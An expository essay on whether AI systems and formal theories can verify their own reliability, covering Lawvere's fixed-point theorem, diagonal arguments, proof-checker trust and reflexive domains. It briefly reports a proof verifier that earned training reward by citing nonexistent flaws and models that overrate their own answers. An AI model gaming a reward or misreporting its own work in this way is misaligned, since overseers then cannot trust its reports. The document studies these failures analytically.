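# Can an AI system verify its own reliability? Lawvere's fixed-point theorem and the limits of self-assessment

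## What would it mean for a system to verify its own reliability?

Self-verification is a system's attempt to establish, by its own means, that its answers are right. The system may be a computer program, a formal theory in mathematics or a trained AI model. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some forms of self-verification are impossible. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere published a theorem that puts the reasoning behind many such results into one short calculation. How much these theorems rule out depends on what we ask the system to do.

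In an experiment from August 2026, one system did several things that are called self-verification. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a language model from OpenAI, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give each a probability of success. Many copies of the model worked on the list over the next three weeks, and a claimed solution counted only after a separate copy had checked its hypotheses, calculations and scope. The team also put the solutions into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Thirteen conjectures were excluded because they had been solved before the forecasts or their wording was faulty. The forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 0.617, which amounts to about 54 solutions, but the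 model found only nine.

### Deciding, proving and estimating

An assessor is any system that gives verdicts on answers, claims or other systems. A verdict may be a word such as "correct" or a number between 0 and 1. An assessor that assesses its own work can attempt three tasks, which people often treat as one.

To decide is to judge correctly whether each answer is right. The copy of ChatGPT that reviewed a claimed solution attempted this. To prove is to give a proof that the method gives only true answers, whatever the question. Nobody in the experiment attempted that for ChatGPT. To estimate is to state how often the answers are right, or how likely a particular one is to be right, as the model did in its forecasts. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) studied two kinds of estimate. It asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true, and separately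 trained them to predict, before any answer was proposed, whether they knew it.

A simple example shows how different these tasks are. Suppose a program is given the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time, with the question "Is this number prime?", and always answers "no". There are 25 primes in that range, so the program is right 75 times. If it attaches "75% confident" to every answer, its stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly. Yet it cannot identify which of its answers are wrong, and no one can prove that all its answers are true, because some are false. The estimate also holds only for this set of questions. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so over that range the same program would be right 83.2% of the time.

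Adding a checker that tries every smaller divisor lets the program decide whether each "no" is correct. But each verdict concerns one number, and any number of them would still not prove that the checker works for all numbers. That requires a general argument. The verdicts also don't determine how often the program will be right in future, because that depends on which numbers people ask about.

A more cautious program tries only the divisors 2 and 3. It answers "not prime" when one of them divides a larger number, and otherwise gives no answer. Every answer it gives is right, because a number with a smaller divisor above 1 is not prime, so those answers need no further check. This proof doesn't show how many numbers the program will answer for (65 of the first 100), or whether 25 or 7 is prime, since the program gives no answer for either.

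Engineers have long used the gap between deciding and proving. They can check a division by multiplying back, allowing for rounding, without proving that the dividing circuit has no faults. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed this kind of check on single outputs into a general method. After Intel's Pentium chip was found to make division errors, Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building such checkers into hardware and software.

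For any of these tasks, an assessor can be total or partial. A total assessor always returns a verdict, while a partial one may return none on some inputs, because it gives up or runs forever. An assessor that prints "don't know" and stops is still total, because "don't know" counts as a verdict. ChatGPT was total as a forecaster, since it gave every conjecture a number, but partial as a solver, since it claimed no answer for 75 of the 100 conjectures.

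An assessor is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. The forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected are miscalibrated in every confidence band.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
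| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 for every conjecture. Its forecasts were still informative, because the share of conjectures solved rose with the forecast until the last band, which held only one conjecture. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is based on nine successes, some of which were not independent because single arguments solved linked problems in groups of two and three. The opposite failure is also possible, since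 a forecast of 0.103 for every conjecture would have matched the overall success rate but given no indication of which problems to try.

### Proof, truth, consistency and soundness

A formal theory consists of a language with a strict grammar, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A machine can check a proof line by line without understanding the subject.

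A theory may prove a false statement or fail to prove a true one. If a theory has a false axiom, it proves at least that axiom. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for any consistent theory with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic, there are true sentences about whole numbers that the theory does not prove.

The statement one proves can also differ from the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, gives two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 refutes the statement. Lean still accepts it as well formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. Similarly, in the conjecture experiment, two of the model's solutions were correct for the questions as listed,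 but the list had dropped a condition from the original problem, and Khaitan and colleagues did not count those solutions.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "the Moon is larger than the Sun" is consistent, but its axiom is false. A less artificial example is standard set theory with the added axiom "set theory contains a contradiction". If this enlarged theory were inconsistent, set theory alone would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if set theory is consistent. So if set theory is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent too, even though its new axiom is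 false. Someone who wants to rely on a system's answers wants the system to be sound, which a proof of consistency does not establish.

### Asking another system

A second system can check a system's doubtful self-assessment, but then the second system must be reliable too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models give an answer more confidence when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found a similar problem in a model that writes mathematical proofs and then grades them 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the model tended to call its proofs correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws, so the team trained its self-grading against that verifier. But the verifier could earn full reward in training by giving a bad proof the correct low score while citing flaws that did not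 exist. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to grade the verifier's reports, using reports that mathematicians had graded by hand. The reliability of the model's grade for its own proof thus depends on the verifier, the meta-verifier and the mathematicians' grading.

Lean shows the same thing under much stricter conditions. A small program, the kernel, checks every Lean proof. In July 2026 it accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to a flaw in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. The code lacked a check, which let the kernel accept a proof of a plain falsehood. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker meant to catch such errors, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

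Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a working proof checker that comes with a proof of its own. Breitner (2026), who supervised the AI that wrote it, says in *Riemann con leche* that the aim is a checker that will never accept a proof of a false statement. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and as de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. It also leaves out possible faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. The assumption about set theory is substantial. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) cite earlier work according to which Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory is consistent together with an axiom asserting that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets.

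So if a second system checks the first, we have to trust the second, and adding a third raises the same question again. A second check is still useful. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the official kernel passed all 175,187 modules and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, citing several checkers in different programming languages. A false proof would have had to get past all of them. Their faults are unlikely to coincide, although faults did coincide over the Collatz conjecture, so using several checkers leaves much less to be taken on trust, though always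 something.

### Systems as their own data

Con-leche is a program written in Lean, and Lean's kernel checked a proof about it. This requires a system that can handle a description of a system, including a description of itself. Such descriptions are possible because a program is a text, and a text can be written as a number. In the standard character code y is 121, e is 101 and s is 115, so the word "yes" becomes 121101115. A statement about the text, such as "it ends in s", becomes a statement about the number, "it leaves a remainder of 115 when divided by 1,000". A program that counts letters can take its own text as input and count the letters in it without containing a copy of itself.

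Gödel applied the same device to sentences and proofs. He encoded each sentence and each proof as a number, so "this is a proof of that sentence" became a relation between two numbers. A theory of arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs. For any given sentence S, one such claim is "if this theory proves S, then S". Löb's theorem is about claims of this form.

The theorems also use the idea of a fixed point. A function assigns one output to each input, and a fixed point of a function g is a value b that g leaves unchanged, so g(b) = b. For example, 0 is a fixed point of halving, and "level" is a fixed point of reversing the letters of a word. Adding 1 to a number has no fixed point, and neither does the operation that turns "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes".

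A system that must reply yes or no cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it replies "yes", the right answer is "no", and vice versa, so the right answer is always the swap of the answer given. To be correct, the system would need an answer that the swap leaves unchanged, and there is none. A partial system can avoid the error by not answering. The situation also changes if the verdict can be any number from 0 to 1, because the counterpart of the swap then sends p to 1 − p, which has a fixed point at 1/2.

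Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates Lawvere's argument in terms of sets and functions. It proves that a system cannot describe every possible pattern of its own properties if some operation changes every value those properties can take, as the swap changes yes and no. The paper's broader claim that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties" goes too far, because the letter-counting program deals with one of its own properties without trouble. It remains to ask which of the three tasks (deciding, proving or estimating) theorems about self-reference rule out, and what assumptions this requires about the questions a system has to cover, the verdicts it can give and its freedom to stay silent.

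## What does Lawvere's theorem say, and what must be true for it to apply?

Suppose three assessors, P, Q and R, each answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Is this assessor reliable?" about all three, including themselves. Each row of the table shows one assessor's answers.

| | on P | on Q | on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | **yes** | no | yes |
| Q | yes | **no** | no |
| R | no | yes | **yes** |

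The bold entries on the diagonal are the assessors' verdicts on themselves: "yes", "no", "yes". Reversing each verdict gives "no", "yes", "no", which doesn't match any row of the table. It differs from P's row in the first place, Q's in the second and R's in the third.

A table of three assessors must miss some patterns, since there are eight possible patterns of three verdicts and only three rows. Adding assessors doesn't fix this. If a fourth assessor, S, gives the verdicts no, yes, no on the first three, the table also gains a column of verdicts on S, including S's own. The swapped diagonal of the larger table starts with no, yes, no and ends with the opposite of S's verdict on itself, so S's row doesn't match it either. The same argument works for an infinite family of assessors, where simply counting rows and patterns is no longer enough to show that a pattern is missing.

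### The theorem for sets

A representation table is a function E that takes two members of a set A and returns a member of a set B. Here A is the family of assessors, B is the set of possible verdicts, and E(a, x) is a's verdict on x. The row of a is the function that sends each x to E(a, x). The representation hypothesis is the assumption that every function from A to B is the row of some a. For sets, Lawvere's theorem reads:

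> If every function from A to B is a row of E: A × A → B, then every function g: B → B has a fixed point.

Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a proof that comes down to four steps:

1. Take any g: B → B and define h(x) = g(E(x, x)). This function looks up each assessor's verdict on itself and applies g to it.
2. Since h is a function from A to B, the hypothesis provides an a whose row is h, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
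3. Put x = a. Then E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).
4. So the verdict b = E(a, a) satisfies g(b) = b.

In step 2, the same a must match h at every x. In the table above, R's row matches the missing pattern on P ("no") and Q ("yes"), and Q's row matches it on R ("no"), but no single row matches it on all three.

Mathematicians mostly use the theorem's contrapositive. If some operation on verdicts has no fixed point, then every table lacks at least one row, and h is such a row. Swapping "yes" and "no", for example, has no fixed point.

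Cantor's theorem, which states that a set always has more subsets than elements, follows directly. Suppose we assign a subset S(a) of A to each element a of A, and let E(a, x) be "yes" if x belongs to S(a) and "no" otherwise. Each subset of A corresponds to a yes-or-no pattern on A, so if the assignment reached every subset, every function from A to {yes, no} would be a row of E. By Lawvere's theorem, swapping "yes" and "no" would then have a fixed point. It has none, so the assignment must miss some subset. One missed subset consists of every x that does not belong to S(x), and *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) points out that this subset is the same thing as the function in Lawvere's proof. Roberts (2021) notes in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* that Cantor's own version used infinite sequences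 of the letters m and w and exchanged the two letters.

### More verdicts do not help

Higuchi also shows that, among ordinary sets, the representation hypothesis holds only if A has at least one member and B has exactly one. If B contains two different verdicts, b₀ and b₁, let g send b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀. This g changes every verdict, so some row is missing. If B has a single verdict, every pattern is the same and the theorem adds nothing new. For ordinary sets, then, the theorem is useful only for proving that something is impossible.

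So letting assessors answer "don't know" doesn't help. The operation that turns "yes" into "no", and both "no" and "don't know" into "yes", has no fixed point. Yanofsky uses a similar operation for a strengthened version of the liar paradox, "This sentence is false or meaningless". There "meaningless" is a third value, and the same argument applies.

Numerical verdicts don't help by themselves either, even though the numerical counterpart of the swap has a fixed point at 1/2. The theorem needs only one operation without a fixed point, such as the one that sends every number below 1/2 to 1 and every other number to 0. To escape the argument, one has to restrict which functions count, so that operations with sudden jumps like this one are excluded.

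### Permitted maps

Lawvere's original theorem is about categories, which allow such restrictions. A category consists of objects and maps between them, with a rule for carrying out one map after another. Sets form a category with functions as the maps. Groups, which are sets with a kind of multiplication, form a category with the functions that preserve the multiplication as the maps. The rows then only have to cover the permitted maps from A to B, and the conclusion applies only to the permitted maps from B to B.

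The proof needs counterparts of pairs and elements. The product A × A replaces the set of pairs and has a diagonal map, which sends x to (x, x). The terminal object, written 1, replaces a one-element set, and every object has exactly one map to it. In sets, a map from 1 to A picks out one element of A, so category theorists call such maps the points of A. An exponential, written Bᴬ, represents the maps from A to B and has an evaluation map that applies them to arguments. A table E: A × A → B corresponds to a map from A to Bᴬ that sends each a to its row. A category with finite products (including 1) and all exponentials is cartesian closed.

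In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a 1969 paper reprinted with a new commentary, Lawvere (2006) calls a map from A to Bᴬ point-surjective if it reaches every point of Bᴬ, that is, if every permitted map from A to B is a row. The map is weakly point-surjective if, for every permitted f from A to B, some row agrees with f at every point of A. This condition is weaker because two different maps can agree at every point. Higuchi's example is a set of three elements, ∗, a and b, with a symmetry that exchanges a and b and that all maps must respect. The only point is ∗, because the symmetry moves the other two. Two different maps to {0, 1} agree at ∗ if one sends everything to 0 and the other sends ∗ to 0 but a and b to 1.

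Lawvere proved that the weaker condition is enough. If some object A has a weakly point-surjective map to Bᴬ, then every map from B to B has a fixed point. The proof uses the same four steps.

Those steps use only the table, so the theorem also holds in categories that have finite products but no exponentials. Lawvere derived this version by embedding such a category in a cartesian closed one, then called that proof "somewhat ridiculous" because the direct calculation is just as simple. Exponentials still helped in finding the theorem, because, as Lawvere remarks, seeing the condition on the table as a kind of surjectivity seems to require thinking of the table as a family of maps.

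The representation hypothesis is easy to overlook. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) states the theorem for "any morphism" from X to Xˣ in a cartesian closed category, without requiring surjectivity. That version is false. Sets form a cartesian closed category, and there are maps from {yes, no} to its set of self-maps, such as the one that sends both elements to the identity function, but the function that swaps yes and no has no fixed point. Being cartesian closed guarantees that an object representing all possible rows exists, but not that every possible row appears in the table.

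The theorem also requires the list to match every pattern exactly, not just closely. The entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* in the online reference work nLab gives an example in which the verdicts are points on a circle. A list of infinite sequences of these points can match any finite part of any sequence as closely as one likes. In the category of spaces that the entry considers, this makes the list an epimorphism, a common substitute for "covers everything". Yet a quarter turn of the circle moves every point, so it has no fixed point and the theorem's conclusion fails.

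The hypothesis can hold when B has many elements, though sometimes only trivially. Reinhart and Stengele (2022), in *Lawvere's Theorem*, observe that every permitted map between groups sends the identity element to the identity element. Each group therefore has only one point, so every table passes the weak test. The theorem then shows only that every permitted map from a group to itself leaves the identity element unchanged, which we already knew. Reflexive domains, whose elements represent all their permitted self-maps, are more interesting cases.

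### What Lawvere unified and what Yanofsky added

Mathematicians had long noticed that the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski looked alike, and Lawvere derived all four from one theorem. Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. In the table for this paradox, the entry in row a and column x records whether x is a member of a. If every property of sets defined a set, every pattern would be a row, which the swap rules out.

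For Tarski's theorem on truth and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, Lawvere turned a formal theory into a category whose maps include its formulas. He counted two formulas as the same map if the theory proves them equivalent. According to an appendix, Gödel's second theorem, which concerns consistency, may also need a specific relation between formulas and their numbers.

Yanofsky's version for sets, published in 2003, covers many more cases, including Turing's halting problem, Rice's theorem about deciding what programs do, and programs that print their own text. Several older paradoxes fit the same kind of table.

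| Case | Rows and columns | Entry in row a, column x | Operation | Missing row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | elements of a set | is x in the subset assigned to a? | swap | elements outside their own subset |
| Russell | sets | is x a member of a? | swap | sets that are not members of themselves |
| Grelling | adjectives | does a describe x? | swap | adjectives that do not describe themselves, such as "long" |
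| Richard | whole numbers | x-th decimal digit of the a-th number that an English sentence describes | d becomes 9 − d | a number that differs from each of them in some digit |

Yanofsky admits that the table doesn't resolve Richard's paradox. The missing number should have no English description, yet "the number whose n-th digit is nine minus the n-th digit of the n-th describable number" seems to describe it. The calculation requires every entry in the table to have a definite value. Lawvere's theorem can't establish whether "describes" is clear enough in English to provide those values, because that is a question about language.

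Yanofsky also proved a more general version that does not use the diagonal. It is enough to change at least one entry in every row, with no two of those entries in the same column. In the table of P, Q and R, P's verdict on Q, Q's verdict on R and R's verdict on P are all "no". Changing all three to "yes" gives a pattern that no row matches either, though none of these verdicts is about the assessor that gives it. A missing row is therefore not evidence that assessors have special trouble assessing themselves, and Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in such arguments.

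### How little the proof uses

The theorem assumes that every permitted pattern is a row, but for a given g the proof uses only the row h(x) = g(E(x, x)). Yanofsky remarks on this gap, and Roberts proves that g has a fixed point if the table contains that row, whatever other rows are missing. A family that covers only a few patterns therefore still leads to a contradiction if it includes its own swapped diagonal. A family can also contain every pattern that anyone cares about, provided the swapped diagonal is not one of them.

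Roberts also removes most of the structure that Lawvere assumed. A standard product comes with projections, which take a pair and return one of its members. The proof doesn't use these projections or the special properties of 1. It needs a way to form pairs and a compatible way to duplicate things.

Roberts's example is the category of countably infinite sets with finite-to-one functions, which send only finitely many elements to any one value. Halving a whole number and rounding down is such a function, while a constant function on an infinite set is not. Projections are not finite-to-one either, because infinitely many pairs share the same first member. Even so, if a table of whole numbers F(a, x) is finite-to-one, then F(x, x) + 1 is too, and for every a it differs from row a at x = a.

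In another respect, Lawvere's version is less general than it looks. Its statement mentions only points, so we can treat maps that agree at every point as the same map. Roberts shows that doing so always gives a category of sets with some structure and functions that preserve it. Yanofsky's version is therefore just as general when its functions are restricted to those that preserve the structure.

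The proof requires duplication because x has to serve as both row and column. In *The No Barber Principle*, Lawrence (2026) looks for a physical model whose rules never need an outside referee, and proposes to prevent these contradictions by excluding a general copying operation. Quantum theory already excludes such an operation, since no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. This helps little with ordinary software, because a computer can copy a program's text any number of times.

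### What a missing row means for self-assessment

Suppose that in the first table P and R really are reliable and Q is not. Then each assessor is right about itself, and P is right about all three. The theorem still holds, but the missing pattern (no, yes, no) is wrong about all three, so nobody would want an assessor that gave it.

The theorem shows only that no assessor in the family gives a certain pattern of verdicts, not that any assessor is wrong about itself. An assessor is wrong about itself only if the truth is the opposite of its verdict. An additional premise, that *the system can act on the opposite of its own verdict*, can make this unavoidable. For example, if you answer "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" with either "yes" or "no", your answer is false. But whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on anyone's verdict, so an assessor of prime numbers can be right every time.

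Lawrence's example shows that the contradiction counts against an assessor only if the system that produces it can be built. A village barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. Suppose the barber is one of the villagers. In a table of who shaves whom, the barber's row would then be the diagonal with every entry swapped, and no villager can have that row. The right conclusion, as Yanofsky puts it, is that there is no such village.

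Sifnaios (2026), in *The gate of self-address*, builds one by adding a single instruction to a language in which self-assessment causes no trouble. The starting point can be a network of on-off components that update by fixed rules. The assessor has to decide whether a chosen component will ever switch on. A network with ten components has at most 1,024 states, so it must repeat a state within 1,024 steps. The assessor can run the network until that happens and always give a correct verdict.

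Then Sifnaios adds an instruction, ASK, that returns the assessor's verdict on the very system that contains it. One can now write a system, call it Z, that runs ASK and switches on exactly if the verdict is "will not switch on". There are three possible outcomes:

- If the verdict is "will not switch on", Z switches on, and the verdict is wrong.
- If the verdict is "will switch on", Z stays off, and the verdict is wrong.
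- If the assessor never returns a verdict, Z waits forever and stays off, and the assessor is partial.

No assessor for the enlarged language is both total and always correct. Besides ASK, Sifnaios's proof needs the language to contain a system that always switches on and one that never does, so that the answer to ASK can determine what Z does. A system that could read the verdict on itself but not act on it would not make the assessor fail.

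This result limits what an assessor can decide, but it implies very little about what it can estimate. An assessor that is wrong about Z may still be right about nearly all other systems and know roughly how often it is right. Sifnaios also considers letting ASK return a provisional verdict from the previous round. Each round's verdict is then easy to compute, but the verdicts for Z alternate forever between "will" and "will not". The proof also assumes that the verdict is definite, and Sifnaios notes that an assessor allowed to answer at random in cases like Z can avoid the contradiction.

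### A checklist

Lawrence breaks Lawvere's argument into five ingredients: rules, an evaluator that can run any rule on any input, a code within the system for each rule, the ability to give a rule its own code as input, and a "twist" that changes outputs. Higuchi adds that anyone applying the theorem must specify which maps count and when two of them are equal.

1. **A complete table.** Every assessor gives a definite verdict in every column. If some assessors are partial, the argument has to treat silence separately, as Sifnaios does.
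2. **A column for each row.** Usually the columns are the assessors themselves. Yanofsky's general version allows other columns, so long as each row can have a different one.
3. **An operation that changes every verdict.** It has to be among the permitted operations. If only continuous operations on the numbers from 0 to 1 count, there is none, because each of them has a fixed point.
4. **A permitted pattern.** The changed diagonal must itself be a pattern of the kind under discussion. Higuchi uses this to show that no computable table contains every computable yes-or-no pattern: if a program can compute the table, another can compute its swapped diagonal.
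5. **A reason to expect the row.** The first four conditions establish that a row is missing. There is a contradiction only if something else, such as a claim that the family covers all patterns, implies that the row is present.
6. **Behaviour that depends on the verdict.** To conclude that an assessor is wrong or silent about a system, one needs a system like Z, which obtains the verdict on itself and does the opposite.

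What the columns stand for also matters. Two programs with different texts can behave identically, and an assessor that reads the texts may give them different verdicts. Sifnaios allows such assessors and therefore uses a fixed-point theorem by Stephen Kleene instead of Lawvere's. Kleene's theorem works with the numbers that encode programs.

The forecasts in the conjecture experiment of August 2026 fail the second condition, because there was one forecaster and the columns were problems in geometry. A model that grades its own finished proof fails the sixth, because the grade cannot change whether the proof is correct. This would be different if the model could learn the grade beforehand and always write a proof that made the grade wrong.

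## What did Soto-Andrade and Varela add, and is the converse true?

Lawvere's theorem shows that a complete table of verdicts guarantees fixed points. The converse would be that if every permitted operation on the verdicts in B has a fixed point, then some family of assessors has a table that contains every permitted pattern of verdicts in B. If the converse were true, the only obstacle to a family of assessors covering every pattern of verdicts about itself would be an operation without a fixed point, such as swapping "yes" and "no".

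The mathematician Jorge Soto-Andrade and the biologist Francisco Varela investigated this converse in *Self-reference and fixed points* (1984). They began with an extension of Lawvere's theorem and proved a stronger version of it. They then conjectured that any structure with the fixed-point property is a retract of a reflexive domain and inherits the property from it. They proved this for one kind of structure, chain-complete posets with continuous maps. Bjoerner returned to the subject in *Reflexive domains and fixed points* (1985), published in the same journal.

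A structure has the fixed-point property if every permitted map from the structure to itself has a fixed point. A reflexive domain is a structure D whose elements represent all the permitted maps from D to D, so each element can act as a function on the others and on itself. B is a retract of D if B sits inside D and some permitted map sends D onto B and leaves every element of B unchanged. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 is a retract of the real line, because we can send every negative number to 0 and every number above 1 to 1, and leave the rest unchanged.

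### How a retract inherits fixed points

Let s be the inclusion of B in D and r the map from D back to B, so that r(s(b)) = b for every b in B. Suppose D is reflexive, and let g be any permitted map from B to B.

1. Turn g into a map on D: start with an element of D, bring it back to B with r, apply g, and return to D with s. Call this map f, so f(d) = s(g(r(d))).
2. By Lawvere's theorem, every permitted map from D to D has a fixed point. So there is a d with s(g(r(d))) = d.
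3. Apply r to both sides. On the left, r undoes s, which leaves g(r(d)) = r(d).

So r(d) is a fixed point of g, and B inherits the fixed-point property from D. But D can lack the property even when its retract B has it. For example, the interval [0, 1] has the property and is a retract of the real line, which lacks it because adding 1 moves every number.

A similar argument gives the table that the converse requires. Let the elements of D be the assessors, and let a's verdict on x be r(a(x)), the result of applying a to x and then using r to map back to B. For any permitted pattern q from D to B, applying q and then s gives a permitted map from D to D, so some element a represents that map. Then a's verdict on x is r(s(q(x))) = q(x), so every permitted pattern is a row of the table. Therefore, if Soto-Andrade and Varela's conjecture is true, the converse of Lawvere's theorem is also true.

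### Building a reflexive domain

An ordinary set with more than one element has more functions from itself to itself than it has elements, so its elements cannot represent them all. A finite structure has the same problem even when the allowed maps are strictly limited. If it has n elements, with n at least 2, the n constant maps and the identity already make n + 1 maps.

The logician Dana Scott found a way around this while looking for a model of the lambda calculus, a notation in which any function can take any function as input, including itself. Scott ordered the elements by information, so that x ≤ y means that y contains all the information in x and perhaps more. A set with such an order is called a partially ordered set, or poset. It is chain-complete if every chain, a collection in which any two elements are comparable, has a least upper bound. The empty chain usually counts as well,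 so the poset has a least element, written ⊥, that carries no information.

Only continuous maps are permitted. Adding information to the input of such a map never removes information from its output, and the map sends the limit of a chain to the limit of the outputs along the chain.

The graph model is a simple reflexive domain whose elements are sets of whole numbers, ordered by inclusion. A function is continuous here if each number in its output depends on only finitely many numbers in the input. A continuous function therefore amounts to a list of rules, such as "if the input contains 3, 8 and 20, put 5 in the output". A whole number can encode each rule, so a set of whole numbers, which is an element of the domain, can encode the whole list. Applying one element to another means reading the first as a list of rules and carrying out those whose conditions the second meets. In this way,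 the elements represent every continuous function.

Scott's own construction can start from any suitable structure D₀ and ends with a reflexive domain that has D₀ as a retract. Soto-Andrade, Jaramillo and colleagues, in *Ouroboros avatars*, describe it in steps like these:

1. Let D₁ be the set of continuous maps from D₀ to D₀. Include D₀ in D₁ by sending each element to the constant map with that value. To come back, send each map to its value at ⊥.
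2. Let D₂ be the set of continuous maps from D₁ to D₁. An element d of D₁ becomes a map on D₁ as follows: go down from D₁ to D₀, apply d, and go back up. The way back from D₂ to D₁ reverses this: go up from D₀ to D₁, apply the map, and go down.
3. Repeat the second step for D₃, D₄ and so on. Each level is a retract of the next.
4. An element of the final domain, D∞, is an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … with one term from each level, where each term is what the next one becomes on the way down.

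The value x(y) is the limit of x₁(y₀), x₂(y₁), x₃(y₂) and so on, which contain more and more information. Scott showed that the elements of D∞ correspond exactly to the continuous maps from D∞ to itself. Taking each element x to its first term, x₀, maps D∞ back onto D₀.

Soto-Andrade and colleagues report that Scott's work inspired the reflexive domains in the 1984 paper. Starting with D₀ = B gives the retract that the conjecture requires.

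The case Soto-Andrade and Varela proved is favourable because every continuous map g on a chain-complete poset with a least element ⊥ has a fixed point. Since ⊥ is below everything, applying g repeatedly gives a chain ⊥ ≤ g(⊥) ≤ g(g(⊥)) ≤ …, and by continuity g leaves the limit of this chain unchanged. The fixed-point property therefore excludes none of these posets, and the theorem shows that all of them are retracts of reflexive domains. The interval [0, 1] with the ordinary notion of continuity is a harder test, since its continuous maps have fixed points for a different reason.

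### Three verdicts

Suppose an assessor can return "yes", "no" or no verdict. We can order these three outcomes by information, with "no verdict" below both "yes" and "no", and neither of those below the other. There are 27 functions from this set to itself, of which 11 preserve the order. Nine of those map "no verdict" to itself and can map "yes" and "no" to any of the three outcomes. The other two are the constant functions "yes" and "no", because a function that maps "no verdict" to "yes" must also map "yes" and "no" to "yes", and the same holds for "no".

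| Operation | no verdict becomes | "yes" becomes | "no" becomes | Permitted? | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swap | no verdict | "no" | "yes" | yes | no verdict |
| always "yes" | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" | yes | "yes" |
| "did it return a verdict?" | "no" | "yes" | "yes" | no | "yes" |
| swap a verdict, turn silence into "yes" | "yes" | "no" | "yes" | no | none |

All 11 permitted operations have a fixed point, and the eight functions without one all break the order. Adding "don't know" as a third answer did not avoid the diagonal argument. The result changes here because the operations are restricted. "Don't know" is an answer that another program can read and react to. "No verdict" means the assessor has not answered, and a program waiting for an answer can't determine whether one will arrive later.

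With these three outcomes as D₀, Scott's construction gives a family of assessors, D∞, whose table contains every continuous pattern of verdicts about its own members. One of its rows is the swapped diagonal, so some assessor a returns the opposite of each x's verdict on itself, or no verdict if x returns none. When x is a itself, the swap must leave a's verdict unchanged, so a returns no verdict on itself.

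When the table is complete, no permitted operation can answer "did it return a verdict?" for every input. An operation that returns "no" on silence must also return "no" when a verdict arrives. A weaker test is permitted, which returns "yes" once it receives a verdict and otherwise stays silent. If the full test were also permitted, combining it with the swap would produce the operation in the last line of the table, and some row would be missing again.

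The assessors are also restricted, because D∞ contains an element ⊥ that carries no information and lies below all the others. An assessor that gives a definite verdict on ⊥ has to give the same verdict on everything, so the only total patterns in the table are "always yes" and "always no". Any assessor that distinguishes between two members of the family gives no verdict on at least one member. So a family can represent all its own permitted patterns of verdicts, but this doesn't help an assessor that has to decide every case.

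### Why a biologist was interested

Varela's interest came from systems that produce themselves. In a living cell, for example, components made by the cell carry out the processes that build it. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and Valdés-Zorrilla, in *A Diagrammatic and Categorical Approach to the Ouroboros Equation*, express this as "metabolism(metabolism) = metabolism", or f(f) = f. The equation is named after the ouroboros, an ancient symbol of a snake eating its own tail. Here f is the function, its input and its output. In ordinary set theory a function is separate from its inputs, but in a reflexive domain the equation makes sense.

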